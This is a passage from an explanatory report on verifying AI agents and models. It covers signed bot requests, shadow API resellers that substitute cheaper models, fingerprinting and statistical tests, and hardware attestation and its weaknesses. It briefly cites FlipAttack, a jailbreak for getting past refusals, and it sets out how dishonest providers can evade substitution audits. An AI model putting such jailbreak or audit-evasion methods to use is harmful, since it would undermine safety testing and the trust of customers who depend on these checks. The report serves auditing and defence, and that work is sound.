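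### Voluntary signing, gatekeepers and tracking

Web Bot Auth is voluntary, so an operator that wants its agent to pass for a human customer will leave out the signature. Meunier and Major insist that a site can learn nothing about a sender from a missing signature. Signing is more useful against impersonation. If OpenAI signed every request from ChatGPT-User and said so publicly, a site could reject unsigned requests under that name, including all of DataDome's fakes. Whether other agents sign depends largely on how sites treat those that do. United's ban gives unauthorised booking agents a good reason not to sign, but a site could encourage signing by offering signed agents faster access.

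Such rewards could also make large intermediaries into gatekeepers. The draft allows a company that handles a site's traffic, as Cloudflare does, to check signatures for the site. Few site owners will want to judge thousands of unfamiliar agents themselves, so many may also let that company decide which agents to admit. A small developer that the company didn't recognise could then lose access to many sites at once. Anyone with a website can publish a key without asking permission, and any site can check signatures itself, but publishing a key doesn't guarantee that sites will admit the agent. Meunier also co-wrote a companion draft on registries of agents, and whoever runs a popular registry could strongly influence which agents sites accept.

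Signatures also make agents easier to track across sites. Every site sees the same key address, which by design stays constant when the operator changes its keys. If a million customers use the travel company's agent, sites learn little about any one of them from the address, but a person who runs an agent from their own domain is easy to follow. Meunier and Major forbid operators from tying a key to a particular human, though in their own example the address of Alice's agent contains her name. They advise anyone who wants an agent to remain unidentified to use a different protocol, which helps only if sites still admit unsigned visitors.

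Credentials tied to a person would make tracking easier still, and a shop that recognised a customer on every visit could use what it knew to set a personal price. Trevor Butterworth of Indicio says credentials can avoid this by disclosing only the facts a seller needs, in a form that sellers can't link to the same person. A shop selling batteries, unlike an airline, doesn't need the customer's name. However, a shop that can't link a customer's visits also can't recognise someone it has banned for fraud, so it has a reason to ask for more than the sale requires.

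## Paid access to a model that may be a different model

A travel company can sign every request its agent sends without knowing which model chooses the flights. Many companies don't run large models themselves but pay for access through an API, a service that takes text from a program and returns a model's answer. Each request names a model, and the reply usually repeats that name, but nothing proves that the named model's weights produced the answer. A provider can therefore charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one, which is called model substitution.

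### Unofficial resellers and the researchers who use them

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a part of this market where customers have little protection. Most of them work at CISPA, a German information security research centre. They define a "shadow API" as a service that resells access to well-known models under its own credentials, bypasses the developers' regional restrictions and doesn't document where it sends its customers' requests. Customers may understandably use one because OpenAI's API isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran, or because official prices can be too high for a student. The researchers are concerned about papers that attribute results to a named model when neither the authors nor the readers can tell which model produced them. They don't treat using a shadow API as misconduct in itself.

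Their search began with papers accepted by two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of these, 2,113 had public code, and 92 of those projects used language models through an API. In 21 of the 92, the code sent requests to a shadow API while keeping the official model's name. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, collected any new shadow addresses, and repeated the search until no more turned up. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The 21 out of 92 is a better guide to how common the practice is than these totals, because the search was not designed to estimate that. However, it covers only two conferences and projects with public code.

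A customer who received the wrong model would struggle to find anyone to complain to. Only one of the 17 services has a valid company registration, and individuals who don't properly disclose their identities run 15 of them. Eleven use open-source software, mostly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI, to manage access keys and route requests between suppliers. If a service buys from another reseller, even its own operator may not know which model is answering. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper.

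### The fingerprints of 24 endpoints

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues directly tested three of the services, which they call A, E and H, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). The results are not direct evidence about the other 14 services.

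The main test was LLMmap, a fingerprinting method. The tester sends questions chosen to draw different answers from different models. Software converts the answers into a list of numbers and compares it with a stored list for each known model. The closest list is the match. LLMmap needs no access to the weights, but it can only identify models already in its collection.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. Another three (12.5%), marked "distant" in the table, matched the right model but were more than 1.25 times as far from the reference as the official service was.

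| Model sold | Match at A | Match at E | Match at H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | correct |
| GPT-5-mini | correct, distant | correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | correct, distant | correct | correct |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | correct | correct | correct |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | correct, distant | Gemma-2-9B |
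| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Six of the eleven mismatches fit an attempt to save money. Four endpoints matched a small open model from another developer, and two appeared to run a reasoning model without its reasoning mode. Service A charged the full official price for GPT-5, and H charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini. The other five mismatches are harder to explain as attempts to save money. A reseller saves nothing by answering with GPT-4o when the customer has paid for GPT-4o-mini, or with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The resellers may have routed those requests carelessly, or the test may have confused two closely related models.

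Even where a mismatch is convincing, the replacement may be misidentified. At services A and E, the supposed GPT-5 lay 20.88 and 23.50 from the reference for GLM-4-9B, a small model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, while the official GPT-5 lay 13.14 from its own reference. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model like GLM-4-9B could hardly have come so close, since Qwen2.5-7B, which is not much smaller, got only 3.33% of those problems right when the researchers tested it separately. The services may have used a stronger model missing from the collection, or a mix of models.

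To estimate LLMmap's error rate, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest tests and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-mismatch rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false mismatch, not eleven. That rate may be higher on a commercial service, which can add its own instructions or change settings in ways the researchers' endpoints did not.

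### Different behaviour, substitution and intent

The largest fall in accuracy came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. LLMmap matched the model behind all three services to Gemini-2.5-flash. But on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's official API and about 37% through each service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have run the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to cut costs. A service could also have shortened the questions or cut off the answers. Each service's answers agreed with Google's in between 49.57% and 49.65% of cases, so a shared cause seems likely, but performance data can't show what it was. The other two models in that comparison, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, stayed much closer to their official versions.

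The paper therefore distinguishes between different behaviour, substitution and intent. The MedQA scores show different behaviour, meaning that a customer of the service doesn't get what the official API delivers. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution, but it is probabilistic and doesn't prove which model is running. Neither shows intent, since a reseller could have been cheated by its own supplier. The paper uses the phrase "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one model's name whose fingerprint matches another, and states that the phrase doesn't establish what the operator meant to do. The phrase is awkward, because most readers will take "deceptive" to mean that somebody lied.

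The difference may not matter to a customer, because a wrong medical answer does the same harm whether it comes from a cheap substitute or a badly configured original. It matters more to safety researchers, who may draw false conclusions about the model they meant to test. One test used FlipAttack, a known trick for getting past a model's refusals, on Gemini-2.5-flash. The answers from the official API scored 0.90 for harmfulness and those from the shadow APIs about 0.67, so anyone who ran the test through a reseller would have thought Google's model safer than it was.

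Customers can't rely on price as a warning either. Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no clear relation between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, although so small a sample could easily miss one. Some resellers now display a "model verification passed" badge, but its reliability depends on the test used.

### Comparing samples of answers

Fingerprinting requires a list of candidate models. Model equality testing, the second method in the study, needs reference answers only from the official service, and checks whether the reseller's answers could have come from the same source. It can therefore detect a substitute that isn't in any fingerprint collection, but it can't identify which model it is.

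The tester sends the same prompts to both services several times and measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both services run the same model in the same way, an official answer should resemble a reseller's answer about as much as two official answers resemble each other. The test combines three averages into one number:

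discrepancy = (similarity within the official answers) + (similarity within the reseller's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

Suppose two official answers agree at 60% of positions on average and two reseller answers agree at 62%, but an official answer and one from the reseller agree at only 50%. The discrepancy is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.22. To check whether chance could explain it, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the discrepancy, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the real one, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two services are the same.

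Zhang and colleagues ran 66 such comparisons, and the test rejected 40 of them, when chance alone would produce about three rejections. The rejections included both of the GPT-5 endpoints whose fingerprints had matched GLM-4-9B, which makes it more likely that those endpoints were not serving an ordinary GPT-5. In the controlled trial, however, this test missed 18.67% of substitutions, while LLMmap missed 5%. It can also reject an honest service that uses different settings, because it compares text rather than weights.

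### Log probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs report the logarithms of the highest ones along with the text. A tester who can see these log probabilities learns much more from each request. If the official model gives "Cancún" a probability of 0.62 and the reseller's endpoint gives it 0.31, that single token is enough to raise suspicion, even though both services return the same word.

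Log probabilities can also reveal the number format that a model uses. Developers often store numbers in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32 to save memory, which leaves wider gaps between representable values. A model first calculates a raw score for each token, then subtracts the same constant from every score to get the log probabilities. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for a constant that, when added to every log probability, gives only values that a particular format allows. In the 16-bit format BF16, scores between 16 and 32 must be multiples of 0.125. If an API returns −0.33, −2.08 and −3.205, adding 20.455 gives 20.125, 18.375 and 17.25, which all fit. Three values could fit by chance, but 20 almost certainly would not. With 20 log probabilities from one request, the method reliably distinguished four common formats. It indicated that GPT-4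 used 32-bit scores and GPT-4o used BF16.

However, log probabilities vary from run to run even on an honest service. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can change with how many other customers' requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may change with it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model set to always choose the most likely token produced 80 different outputs when the same input was run 1,000 times on the same software.

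*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that compares average log probabilities and requests only one token at a time, so regular monitoring is cheap. The test can detect that an API has changed since last week, but it can't detect that a service has run the wrong model since it opened unless the tester has a trustworthy reference.

Karvonen and colleagues take another approach, which needs the provider's help. A model normally picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the provider and the tester share the seed, the tester can run the claimed model and should get nearly the same tokens. Rounding will cause a few differences, but far fewer than a different model would.

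### Providers that try to avoid detection

A dishonest provider can make all of these tests harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested detection methods against such providers and concluded that software alone can't reliably detect substitution.

Quantising the model is the least conspicuous way to cheat. The provider stores the weights in fewer bits, which cuts memory and computing costs but changes most answers little. Cai and colleagues found that tests on the output text need many requests and fail to detect substitutions this subtle. Fingerprinting can miss them too, because a quantised model remains closer to the original than to any other model in the collection. Log probabilities are more sensitive, but variation between runs on production systems can hide the difference. It is also debatable whether quantising counts as substitution. A hash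 of the weights would change, but many providers openly sell 8-bit versions under the model's ordinary name, and customers who know this may be happy to pay less.

A provider can also substitute the model for only some requests. If it sends one request in ten to the cheap model, nine-tenths of a tester's sample is genuine. Any average then moves only a tenth as far as it would under full substitution, so a fingerprint may still match the advertised model.

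Finally, the provider may recognise the test. Benchmarks such as MedQA are public, and so are the questions of a standard fingerprinting tool. A provider could send those questions to the real model and everyone else's to a cheaper one, so the tester would only measure the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2026) describes a test that avoids recognisable patterns. The tester sends the API ordinary users' prompts, once each, and runs the genuine model locally on each prompt many times, say 100. The tester then scores all the answers and ranks the API's answer among the local ones. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should spread evenly. Clustering near the top or bottom indicates a difference between the API and the local model.

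Cai and colleagues favor running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that can attest to what it has loaded. They report only a modest loss of speed. This would deal with all three tactics if the attestation covers the weights and every answer comes from the protected environment. It wouldn't necessarily have explained the MedQA scores, because a service can run the right weights with the wrong settings. A shadow API couldn't produce such an attestation by itself for GPT-5 or Gemini, since only the developers and their partners hold the weights. The reseller would have to pass on an attestation from the official servers, and the official terms forbid reselling.

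### How many requests are enough

Without such hardware, the tester has to rely on samples. Suppose a provider uses a substitute model for 5% of its answers, and a test flags half of those answers as anomalous. Each request then has a 2.5% chance of producing a flag, and the chance of at least one flag in n requests is 1 − 0.975^n. This reaches 95% at 119 requests, which would cost very little.

But suppose the test also flags 1% of honest answers, perhaps because a model occasionally writes something odd. An honest provider would then have a 1 − 0.99^119, or about 70%, chance of being flagged at least once in 119 requests. A customer who cancelled the contract at the first flag would drop most honest providers too.

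The tester therefore has to compare rates. The test flags 1% of the honest provider's answers. It flags 3.45% of the dishonest provider's answers, made up of substituted answers (2.5%) and 1% of the remaining 95% (0.95%). Over 119 requests, the honest provider averages 1.2 flags and the dishonest one 4.1, but the counts often overlap. If the tester accuses only providers with four or more flags, about 3% of honest providers are wrongly accused and only 59% of dishonest ones are caught. Over 1,000 requests, the averages are 10 and 34.5. A tester who accuses providers with more than 20 flags then wrongly accuses fewer than 0.2% of honest providers and misses fewer than 1% of dishonest ones.

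This calculation treats the 1% as known and equal for every honest provider. In practice it depends on how each provider runs the model.

### API-TAIL and partial substitution

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses both partial substitution and the differences between honest providers. An honest provider may set how random the model's answers are, discourage repeated words, or add its own standing instructions, often without telling anyone. These choices tend to affect all the answers, whereas a provider that sends one request in ten to a different model produces a few answers that stand out.

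The test needs only the returned text and a copy of the claimed model's weights. The tester sends 200 different prompts, then has the genuine model calculate how surprising each token of each answer is. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of one half scores 0.69 and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. Some text is naturally unpredictable, so the tester subtracts the surprisal that the genuine model would expect at each position, adds up the differences over the answer, and divides by the standard deviation:

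z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance)

An answer from the genuine model should have a z near zero. An answer from another model may contain words the genuine model would rarely choose there, which raises z.

The tester next adjusts for the provider's settings. One of these, temperature, controls randomness, and a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common. The tester tries 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keeps the one at which the 200 z-scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most of any shift that affects all the answers.

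The tester then counts the answers with a z above 3. To set a limit for this count, the tester runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible settings, finds the count that its samples exceed no more than 5% of the time under each one, and takes the highest. The limits were between 5 and 8 answers in 200. A perfect bell curve would put only about 0.3 of 200 answers above 3, so most of the allowance comes from legitimate differences in settings.

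Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary endpoints that serve two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed answers from six substitute models into the genuine ones. When 10% of the answers were substituted, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and request type. Each test cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Adapted versions of model equality testing and of Zhu and colleagues' test detected nothing under the same conditions, although developers of a new method rarely get the best performance out of competing methods.

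The closest substitute was the hardest to detect. When the provider replaced Qwen3.8-27B with the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, the test detected 10% substitution in only 33% of cases with short answers. With long answers, it caught 69% of cases when one provider hosted the old model, but never more than 7% when the old model ran on the developer's own platform, even with a quarter of the answers substituted and 400 requests. A customer who has paid for an upgrade might therefore never learn that part of the service still runs the old version.

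The results also depend on the tester's list of plausible settings. When the researchers removed the settings that discourage repetition from this list, the test falsely flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 26.9% of the time on short answers. A provider that openly adds its own instructions to every request was flagged in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones, though it may have served the right weights. The tester also needs a copy of the claimed model, so API-TAIL can't check whether a reseller's GPT-5 or Gemini is real.

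### The Pangu dispute

When the weights of both models are available, comparing their hashes can identify only exact copies. It is harder to determine a model's lineage, meaning which earlier model its weights came from.

In July 2025, days after Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub arguing that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B rather than training it from scratch. Pangu Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only a few for each token. Developers can build one by copying the layers of an ordinary model and training the result further, as HonestAGI alleged Huawei had done.

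HonestAGI's test assumes that further training changes a model's individual weights but preserves some broad patterns. A language model is a stack of layers, each with several large grids of weights that determine how the layer relates words to one another. The test calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each grid, which measures how widely they spread. For each type of grid, this gives one number per layer, and the sequence from the first layer to the last serves as the model's fingerprint. The test then calculates the correlation between two models' sequences, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. HonestAGI reported 0.927 for Pangu Pro and Qwen2.5-14B, well above the values for other pairs in its comparison.

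Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and had trained Pangu Pro on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged that some components used open-source code from other models, but said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright. Shared code is weak evidence of copied weights, because two teams can train different models with the same code.

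Members of the Pangu team also objected to the test, saying that the same calculation gave high correlations for other pairs of models from different developers. This objection is serious because models with similar designs may develop similar patterns from layer to layer without sharing any weights, and two sequences that rise together correlate strongly. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98. A score of 0.927 therefore means little until someone has tested many pairs of models known to be related and many known to be unrelated, and shown that the two groups' scores rarely overlap. HonestAGI compared too few models to show this.

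The objection doesn't clear Huawei either, since a test that can't prove copying can't rule it out. Training records would be better evidence. When a developer starts from random weights, the earliest saved versions of the model produce little more than gibberish. A series of saved versions leading from there to the final model would be hard to explain if the model had begun as a copy. But the developer holds those records, so an outsider would need reason to believe they are genuine and complete.

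### Rules against models from particular developers

A government that bars a developer's models from its networks can run into all of these problems, and the purpose of the rule determines which ones matter. If officials fear that a foreign company will collect their data, they need to know who operates the service. Running downloaded Qwen weights in the government's own data centre sends nothing to Alibaba, while an app that uses an American model can still send data abroad. If officials fear a hidden tendency in the weights, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances, they need to know which model the weights derive from, because a renamed copy may keep that tendency.

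A rule about lineage has to state how much inheritance is too much. A company might fine-tune a barred model for a week, merge its weights with those of another model, or train a new model on its answers. In the last case, the new model inherits no weights, so a comparison like HonestAGI's should find nothing, but it may have learned some of the same behaviour. If the rule names only the original model, a supplier can avoid it by renaming a derivative, but an honest supplier may be unable to show that it complies with a rule covering every model with any trace of the original.

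Lineage is even harder to check through an API. A ministry that pays a contractor for GPT-5 could unknowingly receive answers from a Chinese model if the contractor buys from a service like A or E. A fingerprint test might detect the substitution, but the GLM-4-9B matches show that its identification of the replacement can be unreliable. A barred model with a few weeks of extra training may also not match anything in the tester's collection.

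Besides test results, a buyer with enough bargaining power can require the supplier to declare the original model and every later stage of training, hand over the weights for comparison, and accept a penalty for a false declaration. A correlation of 0.927 would then be a reason to demand the training records, which is fairer than using it to justify a ban. This works for a ministry buying a model outright, but a researcher paying an anonymous reseller by the token has no contract worth enforcing, and the service may close by next month.

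## Hardware attestation of a running model

Tests on a model's answers can show only that substitution is more or less likely, so Cai and colleagues favoured attestation from a trusted execution environment (TEE). Chip makers sell this technology as "confidential computing". Their main customers for it, such as hospitals and banks, want to use a cloud company's machines without showing it their data, so proof of which model is running is closer to a by-product.

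### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the travel company buys access to a model from a provider, and the provider rents its machines from a cloud company. Each machine has an Intel or AMD processor and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), which does most of the model's arithmetic. The provider doesn't want the cloud company to copy the model's weights. The travel company wants to get the right model and keep its customers' details private. Both can check the machine with the same kind of exchange. *Remote Attestation*, the AI developer Cohere's documentation for a protected service, describes the customer's check, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes the provider's.

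Attestation starts in the factory, where Intel or AMD certifies a key for each processor and Nvidia certifies one for each GPU. Everyone who relies on it therefore trusts two chip makers to have designed the chips properly, kept the keys secret and certified only genuine chips.

When the machine starts, the processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, which works like a separate computer. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the cloud company's software never holds. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. The platform hashes the firmware, the core of the operating system, the program that runs the model and the rules for what else may run. The GPU measures its own firmware and starts with debugging switched off, and the two chips encrypt the data that passes between them. At this stage both parties trust the chips and their lowest-level code to measure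 correctly. They don't have to trust the cloud company's administrators, who can switch the machine off but shouldn't be able to read its memory or change the hashes.

The virtual machine also generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The verifier then sends a nonce. The processor returns a signed report with the measurements, the security settings and the new public key, and the GPU returns a signed report on its firmware, driver and settings. Two genuine reports don't by themselves show that the two chips are in the same machine. The measured software has to establish that when it connects to the GPU, so the verifier must also trust that software.

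Next, the verifier follows the certificates back to the chip makers. In Cohere's AMD version, the customer's software checks the processor's report but sends the GPU's report to an Nvidia service, which compares it with reference values signed by Nvidia and returns a signed result. Nvidia therefore makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the correct values and checks the report. In the Intel version, a service called Intel Trust Authority checks the reports and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes. Customers can ask for proof that this service runs unmodified code inside Intel's protected hardware, which reduces their reliance on Intel's staff but not on its chips.

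If the signatures are valid, the verifier compares the measurements with an approved list, trusting whoever wrote it. The machine's disk holds only an encrypted copy of the weights, and a key-release authority applies the provider's conditions and sends the decryption key only to a machine that passes. The provider has to trust the authority's administrators, since a corrupt one could approve any machine. Once the machine passes, the travel company's software encrypts each request with the virtual machine's public key, so no other machine can decrypt it, even if the cloud company diverts the traffic.

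### What the measurement covers

An attestation identifies a model only if the measurement includes the weights. Cohere's documentation lists measurements of the firmware, the operating system kernel, the inference program, the container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver, but it doesn't list the weights separately. A service can load the weights from another file after start-up, and its report could then match the approved list whichever model the machine runs.

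One solution is to put a hash of the weights in the measured software and have the program refuse to load any other file. Encrypting the weights protects the provider against theft, but it is not enough for the travel company. The key opens only a file that the provider encrypted, and the provider could have encrypted a cheaper model.

A hash of the weights still has to be matched to a model's name. The travel company can do this itself for an open model by downloading the weights and computing the hash, but for a closed model it has to trust the provider, or an auditor who has examined the weights, to say which model the hash belongs to. Without a trusted match, the company can use the hash only to check whether the model has changed.

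The measurement also describes the machine at launch, so if an attacker takes over the inference program through a bug an hour later, the next report may look the same. Cohere says its result reflects the environment's current state because the customer's software requests new evidence each session, but a fresh signature can still cover old hashes. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code, a malicious software image from the model provider, or an application that records customers' prompts.

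Designers can limit changes to a server after launch by leaving out the means to make them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The design forbids any interface that would let Apple's engineers bypass the privacy protections, even in an emergency, and any mechanism for expanding privileged access while the server is running, such as loading more software. These restrictions make a report on the launch state better evidence of what is running later, provided the approved software has no serious bugs, but the report still doesn't show how the model will behave.

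### Approved versions and Apple's public log

NVIDIA leaves the model's owner to define the approved measurements. That suits an owner worried about theft, but a customer who does not trust the owner needs a way to check those measurements. Cohere publishes its software as open source with reproducible builds, so anyone who compiles the same source should get the same file and therefore the same hash. Outsiders can then match an approved hash to code they can read, although few customers will do this themselves.

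A dishonest provider could still approve a special version and use it on one customer. A transparency log makes that much harder to hide. In a typical design, the log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, until a single top hash covers the whole log. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular version is included. Removing or editing an old entry changes the top hash, so anyone who kept a copy of that hash can detect the change. The log's operator could still show one log to the public and another to the targeted customer, so outsiders have to compare the top hashes they receive.

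Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute. In its 2024 announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promised that devices would send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Researchers can use the tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* to check the log's consistency, download each release and run it in a virtual machine. Apple allowed itself up to 90 days to publish each version's software after adding it to the log, according to a copy of the announcement on ComputerBase, a German technology site. A bad version could therefore be in use for weeks before outsiders could examine it, but Apple couldn't later deny having approved it.

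The log doesn't protect users if the attestation itself is false. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review, objected that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple designs the servers' chips, certifies them and runs the data centres, so if it were dishonest, it could have a server attest to a software version listed in the log while running another.

Apple has since spread some of that trust across other companies. On 8 June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation now depends on at least two independent vendors, so forging it should require more than one company's keys. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the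 service. Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept. It said the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview.

### The cost on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

Encryption slows a model down, but usually not by much. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured the loss on the H100, a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a machine with eight newer B200s and two Intel processors, and ran each workload with and without protection. (MiniMax-M2.7, in the table, is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights.)

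| GPUs | Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Llama2 inference | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 4 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 inference | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 × B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 inference | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 × B200 | inference, patched software | under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 1 × B200 | inference, standard software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
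| 8 × B200 | training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The H100 losses shrank as request batches and inputs grew. The two papers used different models and software, so the table doesn't show that Blackwell itself is faster at this than Hopper.

The large loss with standard software comes mainly from how the processor sends commands to the GPU. Protection encrypts each command, and Asad and Grunseid found that sending one took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. They then simulated one step of text generation, which needs about 181 commands. It took 6,358 microseconds with protection and 2,644 without. The added time to send commands accounts for about 2,200 of the 3,700 extra microseconds. When the software recorded the whole sequence and submitted it as a single command, the step took 2,589 microseconds with protection and 2,500 without.

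Several GPUs working together also have to encrypt the data they send one another. Training involves a lot of this traffic, and better software doesn't remove the slowdown so easily. The arithmetic inside each GPU runs at nearly full speed in either case.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, though they published unfavorable results too. They also report that an early, careless run showed a 16% performance loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%. They didn't measure how long attestation or start-up takes, or test whether the protection works. Still, their results suggest that performance loss is a weak reason for a provider to refuse to offer attested inference on recent hardware.

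### What cloud and model providers offer

A customer who runs an open model on rented machines can already get most of this. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Google Cloud's Confidential Space, a protected environment in which several parties can pool data, was generally available with Hopper GPUs. Its users can have Intel check the attestation, so they don't have to rely on Google alone to verify its own machines. Google also opened a preview of confidential virtual machines with a Blackwell GPU, the RTX PRO 6000.

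*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, examined documentation from four providers of the best-known closed models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. None of them let customers of its model API verify that a protected machine had produced an answer. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that a regulator could require such attestation within two to three years.

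Ansari's documentation dates from 22 May 2026, and the announcements since then haven't closed the gap. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI previewed a system that looks for misuse across a customer's requests without letting staff read them. It offers some customers storage encrypted with keys they control, but no attestation they can check. OpenAI is at least considering the technology, since *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by its employee Tetali, discusses remote attestation as a basis for such safeguards.

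Anthropic has described a design in which attestation determines which software may use the keys to customers' data and the model's weights. The fuller version, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), treats letting customers verify the software as optional. The paper acknowledges that customers who can't verify it have to trust the model's owner.

Cohere, which Ansari didn't survey, says it gives customers this evidence by attaching to every answer from its protected service an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check. This shows that a model developer can offer attestation to paying customers, so the larger companies probably have commercial or organisational reasons for not doing so.

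An attestation label on another company's service may not cover the machine that runs the model. Phala, which sells confidential computing, lists Anthropic's model with "Intel TDX" under attestation on its catalogue page *Claude Opus 4.8*. But Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, and Phala's *Private Inference* describes a check on Phala's gateway, the machine that receives the customer's request. The label therefore probably refers to the gateway.

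Some advertised attestations are also hard to obtain. In *Is private inference real yet?*, a developer who publishes as amiller tested several services. Venice replied that no attestation was available for one model, and requests for others timed out, possibly because of a temporary fault. Even passing attestation doesn't guarantee end-to-end privacy. Until spring 2026, for example, the operator of another service, NEAR, could rewrite the address its gateway used to find the machines running the models. NEAR has since removed that address and made the gateway check each machine, but amiller still lists open problems.

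Google's consumer service, Private AI Compute, resembles Apple's. Google publishes hashes of the service's software, and the security firm NCC Group has audited it, according to eWeek's *Google’s Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple’s Approach to Secure Cloud AI*, but Google controls the infrastructure. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify.

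### When the operator holds the machine

All of these checks assume that the secret keys stay inside the chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they used physical access to servers to obtain attestation keys, then passed GPU attestation for work running outside the protected environment. A report forged this way has a valid signature, a fresh nonce and measurements from the approved list, so the verifier can't tell it from a real one. How far a verifier can trust an attestation therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine and what they would gain by cheating.

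In the travel company's case, the machine is held by the cloud company, which earns the same rent whichever model the provider runs and could lose many customers if it were caught forging reports. The attestation protects against more likely problems, such as a provider that loads the wrong version, an administrator who misuses remote access, or an attacker who breaks in over the network.

Suppose the provider owns the data centre. It charges for an expensive model and would save money on every request by running a cheap one. It can also work on its servers in private for as long as it likes. The travel company receives the same kind of report as before, but from the party it suspects. Attestation is weakest in this situation, where a customer would most like to rely on it.

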